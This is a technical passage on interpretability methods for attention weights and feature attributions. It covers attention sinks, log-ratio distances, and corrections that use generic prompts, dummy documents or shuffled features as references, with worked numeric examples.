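Papamichalis and Ruane found that variation in the sink's share between heads is a better predictor of whether to drop or keep the sink than its average size. They measured this variation with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was at most 0.36 in the three models where dropping the sink helped and at least 0.42 in the six where keeping it was better. Average size does not predict which treatment works, since GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have an average sink of 0.68 and gave opposite results.

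Including the sink only adds noise if it is nearly the same in every head, because it then barely distinguishes them. But if some heads have large sinks and others have almost none, the difference may separate heads with different functions.

But the thresholds came from the same nine models that they separate. To test the rule, Papamichalis and Ruane fixed it in advance and applied it to three new models. The rule makes no prediction for values between 0.36 and 0.42.

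| Model | Variation in sink share | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.51 | Keep the sink | Confirmed: perplexity 105 with the sink, 1,161 without (67 before pruning) |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.42 | None, too close to the threshold | Keeping the sink was better |
| OPT-125M | 0.28 | Drop the sink | Failed: the best result, 57, came from keeping it (47 before pruning) |

The one success is weak evidence that the rule transfers, because DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2, which was among the original nine models. The failure, in OPT-125M, was mild. No criterion did much damage at 20%, and dropping the sink was slightly better in the any-layer version (59 compared with 63). Papamichalis and Ruane present the rule as a description of the first nine models, not as a procedure to follow.

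### Zeros and very small weights

A log-ratio needs two positive numbers, but masked tokens have a weight of zero. Papamichalis and Ruane handle this by comparing rows only on tokens that are unmasked in both. This is reasonable for two heads with the same mask, but it hides a real difference when one head can attend to the whole text and the other only to a window of recent tokens.

Analysts can also replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. If the other weight is 0.2, replacing a zero with 10⁻⁶ gives a log-ratio of 12.2, and replacing it with 10⁻⁷ gives 14.5. Papamichalis and Ruane tried replacement values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ and found no effect on how often comparisons reversed. But their fixed windows contained no zeros, so the check does not show that the choice is harmless.

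Greenacre and colleagues distinguish true zeros from amounts too small to detect. In their soil survey, 3,883 values (about 1.1% of the data) were zero because an element was below its detection limit, and they replaced each one with two thirds of the smallest positive value for that element. They consider it wrong to replace a true zero with an invented value. A masked token's weight is a true zero, as are the weights that α-entmax sets to zero and the importance of a feature that a decision tree never uses.

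Very small weights cause a related problem. Compare the row (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) with two others:

| Other row | Aitchison distance | Total weight that moved |
|---|---|---|
| (0.39, 0.60, 0.01) | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| (0.60, 0.3999, 0.0001) | 3.77 | 0.0099 |

The second row is six times as far away, although hardly any weight has moved and the head's output would normally be almost the same. When most tokens in a head get tiny weights, the distance can mainly reflect differences that don't affect the model.

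Papamichalis and Ruane checked how serious this was in their data and found that pairs of weights in which the smaller was below 10⁻⁶ contributed at most 4.6% of the squared content distance in GPT-2, and less than 1% in every other model. The most extreme weights were therefore not the main influence. Weights around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ could still have a large effect on the distance, although they also contribute very little to a head's output. The check also used rows averaged over many texts, and single rows can contain much smaller weights.

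### Negative attributions and uncertain sinks

If three features have attributions of 1.0, −0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratio between the second and either of the others is undefined, because a negative number has no real logarithm. Dropping the signs makes the calculation possible but, as with percentages, hides whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Log-ratios are also sensitive to small changes in attributions near zero. If an attribution falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its log-ratio drops by 4.6, which is more than if it had fallen from 1.0 to 0.02. For signed attributions, it is usually better to compare the raw values.

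In attention, the content distance also depends on which tokens count as sinks. Counting the first four tokens as sinks instead of only the first reversed up to 18% of comparisons by content distance, compared with up to 21% by Jensen-Shannon. Papamichalis and Ruane say that the content distance was less sensitive in every model, but their figures for ViT-B/16 show it was slightly more sensitive, with 1.2% of comparisons reversed compared with 1.0% for Jensen-Shannon. Log-ratios therefore reduce this dependence on the choice of sinks only slightly.

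Leaving out more tokens never increases the Aitchison distance between two rows. Papamichalis and Ruane count this property as an advantage, while Greenacre and colleagues regard it as unnecessary. It holds because the squared distance is a sum over parts, so the distance also grows whenever an analyst adds parts, even random ones. Averaging over the parts instead would lose this guarantee but make it easier to compare studies with different numbers of parts.

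### The case for simpler ratios

Forty years after Aitchison presented his approach, Greenacre and colleagues concluded that many of its users had made it too complicated. They mainly criticise converting a composition into a full set of balances, which preserves all the Aitchison distances exactly. An analyst must choose how to split the parts into two groups, then split each group again, and so on. With ten parts, there are 34,459,425 ways to do this. Software often picks one by default, and users then have to interpret ratios of geometric means that they did not choose.

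They also object that people often misread a balance as a comparison of two totals. Greenacre suggests comparing the totals directly. With a government budget, for example, one can take the logarithm of the ratio of defence plus economic spending to health plus education spending.

The difference matters for an image's share of attention. In the earlier case, 500 image tokens have an exponential of 2 each, and the text grows from 100 to 1,500 tokens with an exponential of 1 each.

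| Image compared with text | 100 text tokens | 1,500 text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the totals | 2.30 | −0.41 |
| Log-ratio of the geometric means | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Balance, with its scaling constant | 6.33 | 13.42 |

The totals show that the image's share of attention falls, while the geometric means show that the scores stay the same. The balance doubles only because its scaling constant depends on the number of tokens in each group, so it is a poor choice when the text grows.

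A similar problem arises when an analyst splits one part into ten equal pieces. Together the pieces contribute ten times the variance of the original part, although the sample hasn't changed. Greenacre and colleagues recommend weighting the parts in such cases, for instance by their average shares, which also reduces the influence of rare parts. For attention, this would limit the effects of tiny weights and of cutting the same picture into more tokens, but the analysis would no longer treat all tokens alike.

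Another alternative from Greenacre and colleagues replaces the logarithm with a power, such as the square root. This accepts zeros but is only approximately coherent, and the approximation can be poor when the sink is large. Papamichalis and Ruane tested the Hellinger distance, which is proportional to the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the weights. Dropping the sink reversed 18% to 44% of comparisons with this distance, about as many as with the ordinary measures. Greenacre and colleagues' full method might do better, because it adds a standardisation that those tests did not include.

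Their simplest proposal is to use additive log-ratios with a carefully chosen reference. In the soil data, they tried each of the 52 elements as the reference and measured how well the distances between samples matched those from all the log-ratios together. They chose aluminium, which gave a correlation of 0.990 and whose share was also very stable. Silicon gave 0.963, although the logarithm of its share varied least from sample to sample. With a reference like aluminium, each log-ratio is nearly the logarithm of the other element's share plus a constant, which makes it easy to interpret.

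However, if a part's share is stable, its raw amount doubles whenever the total doubles. This hardly matters for the soil samples, because their total depends on how much material the laboratory processed. But a model's total attribution can double because the prediction has moved twice as far from the baseline, and a reference chosen for its stable share would hide that change.

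## Corrections that use a reference from outside the explanation

The ratios within a list of shares cannot show which part changed. To find that out, an analyst needs something that stayed constant or can reasonably be treated as constant. Biologists, for instance, sometimes add a known amount of foreign DNA to every sample before sequencing. Suppose A, B and C have raw amounts of 10, 6 and 4, and the laboratory adds 5 units of a reference substance.

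| | Share of B | Share of the reference | B ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24% | 20% | 1.2 |
| A triples | 13% | 11% | 1.2 |
| B and C fall to a third | 11% | 27% | 0.4 |

The added substance lets the laboratory tell that B stayed the same in one of the last two rows and shrank in the other. Without it, those rows would have identical shares.

Interpretability researchers have tried several substitutes for the added DNA. They run the model again with a neutral prompt, insert a meaningless document or feature, or remove a part and measure how the output changes. These methods differ in what they hold constant.

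### Dividing by the attention for a generic prompt

A model that answers questions about images may attend strongly to the same few image tokens whatever the question. To correct for this, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, run the model twice on the same image, once with the question and once with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They take the attention weights from the position where the answer begins and divide each image region's weight in the first run by its weight in the second, which gives what they call relative attention.

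For a single head, the algebra is short. Write s for a token's attention score with the question and Z for the sum of the exponentials in that row, and s′ and Z′ for the same quantities with the generic prompt. The weights are e^s/Z and e^s′/Z′, so:

relative attention = e^(s − s′) × Z′/Z

The first factor depends on how much the token's own score changed between the prompts. The second is the same for every token in the row but depends on all the other scores, including those of the text. The following example uses two made-up questions about one image with three regions and leaves out the text for simplicity.

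| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt: exponentials | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| First question: exponentials | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| First question: ratio of weights | 0.63 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| First question: difference in percentage points | −18.75 | +26.25 | −7.5 |
| Second question: exponentials | 30 | 18 | 4 |
| Second question: ratio of weights | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Second question: difference in percentage points | +7.7 | +4.6 | −12.3 |

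Within each question, the ratios rank the regions correctly by score change, and B's ratio is three times C's. Between the questions, B's ratio drops from 1.88 to 1.15 although its exponential tripled in both, and C's drops from 0.63 to 0.38 although its score never changed. The generic prompt is a second attention row with its own total, unlike the added DNA, which is a fixed quantity. So to compare the two maps, we would still have to assume that some token, such as C, kept its score.

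When one map is subtracted from the other, the differences sum to zero because both rows sum to one, so a rise in one region still forces a fall elsewhere. The differences also depend on the starting weights. With the first question, A and C have unchanged scores, but A loses more than twice as many percentage points as C.

Division removes a sink well. In LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in the study, the image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so their keys are the same in both runs and only the query differs. A token whose key scores high with both queries therefore gets no advantage from it. But division exaggerates changes in tiny weights. A token whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10, while one that rises from 0.05 to 0.20 has a ratio of 4.

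The derivation holds for one head, but Zhang and colleagues average the weights over all the heads in a layer before dividing. The common factor no longer cancels, because each head has its own. Suppose one head gives regions A and B weights of 0.4 and 0.1 with the generic prompt, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.4. With the question, the only change is that a text token's score rises in the first head, which doubles that row's total. The first head's weights for A and B fall to 0.2 and 0.05. A's average goes from 0.25 to 0.15 and B's from 0.25 to 0.225, so their ratios are 0.6 and 0.9. B ranks above A, although neither region's score changed in either head. Dividing within each head before averaging would have avoided this.

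### What relative attention has been good for

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models fail on small details because they attend to the wrong part of the image. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and added up the relative attention inside the box that contains the answer. They divided this sum by the average for all boxes of the same size in the same image. For a single head, this second division cancels Z′/Z, so a longer question or a larger sink doesn't change the result. The measure is still relative, because more attention to another part of the image lowers it.

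The result was above 1 in most layers of every model tested, and about equally high for right and wrong answers. So the models seem to find small details even when they misread them, and high relative attention to the right region is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

The map is used to choose a part of the image to enlarge, and the model then answers from the original image and the enlarged crop together. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%. Weighting the attention by gradients, which needs no second prompt, gave 56.1%. The main comparison doesn't include crops chosen by raw attention, so it shows that cropping helps but not how much the generic prompt contributes.

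One test of the method does compare separate maps. For the very large photographs of the V\* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues cut each image into blocks, compute relative attention for each block in a separate run, and join the maps before choosing the crop. Each block has its own Z′/Z, so a block could score highest because of its total rather than its content. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy still rose from 47.6% to 62.3% when they added this step. Perhaps the totals differ little between blocks of one photograph, or the gain from seeing more detail outweighs the errors.

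Comparisons between models need more care. *Thinking Without Images* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method increased a model's attention coverage of the image regions that hold the evidence. If someone tested such a claim with relative attention, a higher value after training could come from a change in either model's totals. The ratio of one box to other boxes in the same map would be a safer measure.

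### Subtraction and projection

*HiDe* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts instead of dividing. It computes a separate map for each meaningful word in the question, smooths it, and rescales it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. It processes maps from a generic "search" prompt in the same way, then subtracts their average from each word's map.

The rescaling removes the fixed sum but introduces a fixed maximum, which has much the same effect. Weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 are rescaled to 1, 0.33 and 0. If the first region's exponential triples, the weights become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, which are rescaled to 1, 0.08 and 0. The second region's rescaled value falls by about three quarters even though its score hasn't changed.

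On V\*, the subtraction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 91.1% to 92.1%, a difference of two of the benchmark's 191 questions. Choosing the meaningful words had helped more, raising accuracy from 86.9% to 91.1%.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R3Sieve*, compare raw attention, the ratio, the difference and a new method, projection, on the same benchmark with Qwen3-VL-4B. Projection works as follows:

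1. For each token of the question, rescale its attention to the image so that the weights sum to one, and take their square roots. Each token now has a vector of length 1.
2. Do the same for each token of the prompt "Describe the image."
3. From each question vector, subtract the part that some weighted sum of the generic vectors can reproduce.
4. Score each image region by the sum of its squared remainders over all the question tokens.

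All four methods had to select regions of the same total size. At every size tested, projection covered more of the least-covered object than the others did and led to the highest accuracy. Cao and colleagues say this is because the generic attention has several spatial patterns and projection removes them all, while the ratio and the difference use one average map. That is plausible, but unlike the other methods, projection also uses square roots and keeps the question's tokens separate, and either could have helped.

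Removing the projection step from the full system lowered accuracy on V\* from 95.3% to 93.7%, a difference of three questions. McNemar's exact test, which counts only the questions on which two versions disagree, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 for a net difference of three. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that the step itself improves accuracy.

Projection scores have no fixed sum. With ten question tokens, the squared entries add up to 10 before the projection, and afterwards to 10 minus the part the generic prompt explains. But squaring the remainders discards their signs. In the earlier example with one question token and one generic token, A, B and C score 0.015, 0.049 and 0.006 on the first question. If B's exponential had fallen from 6 to 2 instead of rising to 18, the scores would be 0.010, 0.033 and 0.004. B would still come first, although the model would be attending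 to B less than it does with the generic prompt.

The scores don't make separate maps comparable either, because the first step divides by each token's total attention to the image. In a figure that follows one example through the layers, Cao and colleagues give each map its own colour scale and note that readers can compare where the attention falls but not how strong it is.

### Dummy documents and empty questions

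Language models that answer from a set of retrieved documents tend to give more attention to the documents at the beginning and end of the prompt. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, measure this preference with a dummy document. They assume the average attention weight on a document is its relevance plus a bias that depends only on its position, plus some noise. The dummy's relevance is the same everywhere, so if it gets more attention in first place than in tenth, the difference must come from position. Subtracting the dummy's attention from a real document's attention at the same position leaves the real document's relevance plus a constant.

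The test used Vicuna, an open language model, with the only document containing the answer placed in the middle of the prompt. The table gives the proportion of questions for which that document ranked in the top three.

| Ranking by | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 15% |
| Raw attention | 36% | 21% |
| Attention minus the dummy's | 74% | 68% |
| Likelihood of the question given the document | 69% | 58% |

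The correction greatly improved on raw attention, which did little better than chance here. It is more reliable than a correction based on a generic image prompt, because the documents compete within one prompt and the dummy occupies the same position as the document it corrects. It requires one extra run of the model for every position. Hsieh and colleagues also use the corrected values to redistribute attention among the documents while keeping its total the same. This raised answer accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle.

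The softmax gives a reason to divide by the dummy's weight instead of subtracting it. If position adds a constant to a token's score, it multiplies the token's exponential. Suppose a relevant document's exponential is three times the dummy's, and being in first place quadruples both. Ignoring changes in the softmax total, the values would be 12 and 4 in first place and 3 and 1 in the middle. The ratio is 3 in both places, but the difference falls from 8 in first place to 2 in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues tried a version with logarithms, which amounts to division, and it fitted their data about as well as the additive version, with a rank correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.76. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers, so the rule for a single softmax may not describe the result.

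Later methods replaced the question instead of the document, which takes only one extra run. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) ranks documents by the attention they receive from the question minus the attention they receive from "N/A" in its place. This removes attention to punctuation and other meaningless tokens. *ReAttn* (2026) keeps the subtraction and notes that raw attention also favours long documents.

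An empty question is a good reference only if the rest of the prompt is neutral. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2026) finds that it often isn't, because detailed instructions about which documents to prefer stay in the prompt when "N/A" replaces the question. Suppose such instructions raise a relevant document's attention to 0.08 without a question, and the question raises it to 0.10. An irrelevant document might go from 0.02 to 0.05. Subtracting the reference leaves 0.02 for the relevant document and 0.03 for the irrelevant one, which reverses their ranking. Karypis and colleagues propose controlling how much of the instructions enters the reference run.

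Generic image prompts probably share this weakness. If a question asks about the main subject of a photograph, a request to describe the photograph will also draw attention to that subject, and the correction will remove some of the signal.

Other methods avoid the extra run for each prompt. *Attention Basin* (2025) measures a model's preferred positions once, on a small set of examples, then moves important documents to those positions. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates the bias from the documents in the prompt that get little attention, assuming that most of them are irrelevant. This reference again comes from inside the list, much like the biologists' assumption that most parts did not change. The correction was not enough to sort the documents in one pass.

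### Features that cannot matter

For models that use tabular data, an analyst can create an uninformative feature or target. In 2010, Altmann and colleagues proposed shuffling the target, such as whether each customer repaid a loan, so that it no longer has any connection to the features. The analyst then retrains the model on the shuffled data, records every feature's importance, and repeats the process many times. If a feature's importance in the shuffled data is at least as high as its real importance in 3 of 100 repetitions, its p-value is about 0.03. The method also corrects for measures that favour some features, such as those with many categories, regardless of the target.

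Boruta, a feature-selection method from the same year, shuffles the features instead. It adds a shuffled copy of every feature to the data and trains a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the originals and copies together. A feature scores a hit if it is more important than the most important copy. After many runs, Boruta keeps the features with more hits than chance would explain. If a feature had a 50% chance of a hit in each run, it would score 15 or more hits in 20 runs about 2% of the time.

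A shuffled copy can settle the question about the bank's credit-scoring model, as long as the analyst uses raw importances or their ratios.

| | Raw income | Raw copy | Total | Income share | Copy share | Income ÷ copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| New version, if another feature grew | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 15% | 2.5% | 6 |
| New version, if income lost half its effect | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15% | 5% | 3 |

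When another feature grows, the copy's share falls by the same factor as income's, so comparing shares within a single model does no harm. But if a team kept the old copy's 5% as a permanent threshold, a feature with a raw importance of 0.8 would fail the test when its share dropped from 8% to 4%, although it is still 1.6 times as important as the copy.

Shuffling the target needs more care, because each repetition trains a new model with its own total importance. Suppose shallow trees give four features raw importances of 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, and about 0.01 each once the target is shuffled. The second feature is four times as important as it would be by chance. But as shares, the real importances are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the shuffled ones are 25% each, so the second feature seems less important than noise. The problem is smaller with fully grown trees, because they can fit even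 a shuffled target in their training data, which makes the totals nearly equal.

A copy's raw importance can also change. It depends on the shuffle, the amount of data and the depth of the trees, and adding a strong feature may reduce the number of splits that use the copy by chance. Since the copy's importance is close to zero, small changes in it have a large effect on the ratio. If it were 0.25 instead of 0.5, income's ratio would double from 6 to 12. Averaging over many shuffles helps, but a shuffled copy is better for showing whether a feature matters at all than for measuring how much its importance has changed.

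### Reporting the total and removing parts

If the tool has already computed raw amounts, the simplest correction is to publish the total next to the shares, so that readers can convert the shares back to raw amounts. For signed attributions, the total to publish is the sum of absolute values that the analyst divided by, and the percentages have to keep their signs.

This does not work for attention rows, because the overall level of the scores, and therefore the sum of their exponentials, is arbitrary. The length of the vector that each token adds to the head's output is a better figure to report alongside the weights.

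Another option is to remove a part and measure the change in the output. The result is in the units of the output, and a larger effect for one part does not lower the others. Cao and colleagues did this for 115 questions about objects' attributes, such as colour. They covered the object with a grey patch and measured how far the right answer's logit fell relative to that of the strongest wrong answer. A grey patch might disturb the model wherever it is, so they also covered an area of the same size elsewhere in the image as a reference. Covering the object reduced this difference by 13.3 more than covering the other area did. The additional fall was 1.5 even for the 15 questions the model had originally got wrong, so the object had influenced those answers too, which an attention map could not have shown.

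Removal requires at least one extra run per part, and more if the analyst retrains the model each time. Testing 500 image tokens one at a time takes at least 500 runs, and testing every pair would take another 124,750. The result also depends on what replaces the missing part. A grey patch, a blurred patch and a patch from another photograph can have different effects. Masking a token in an attention row raises the weights of all the others.

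The main weakness is that removing one part has little effect if another can take its place. Suppose a model adds 10 to a customer's risk score because of two records of missed payments, A and B.

| Rule | Fall after removing A | Fall after removing B | Fall after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 6 and B adds 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Either record is enough to add 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The model adds 10 only if it has both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

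In the second row, removing one record at a time would make it seem that neither matters. In the third, the two effects add up to twice the real total. Converting removal effects to percentages would hide both problems, so it is better to report the raw effects, along with the effect of removing related parts as a group.

Cao and colleagues found a similar effect when they blurred everything except the object. Blurring raised the number of correct answers from 100 to 108 out of 115, but only from 112 to 113 when the model also had an enlarged view of the object. The second gain was smaller partly because there was little room left for improvement. Even with the enlarged view, blurring increased the right answer's lead by 1.4 on average, so the background was still a distraction, but the gain in accuracy from blurring it depended on what else the model was given.

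Whether to discount interchangeable parts depends on what the scores are used for. *R3Sieve* chooses its crops with a score that gives two regions with identical remainders at most 1/2 each. This discount raised accuracy on V\* from 93.7% to 95.3% when the system picked its three crops one by one, counting only what each added to those already chosen. But it lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 90.1% when the system ranked the crops separately and took the top three.
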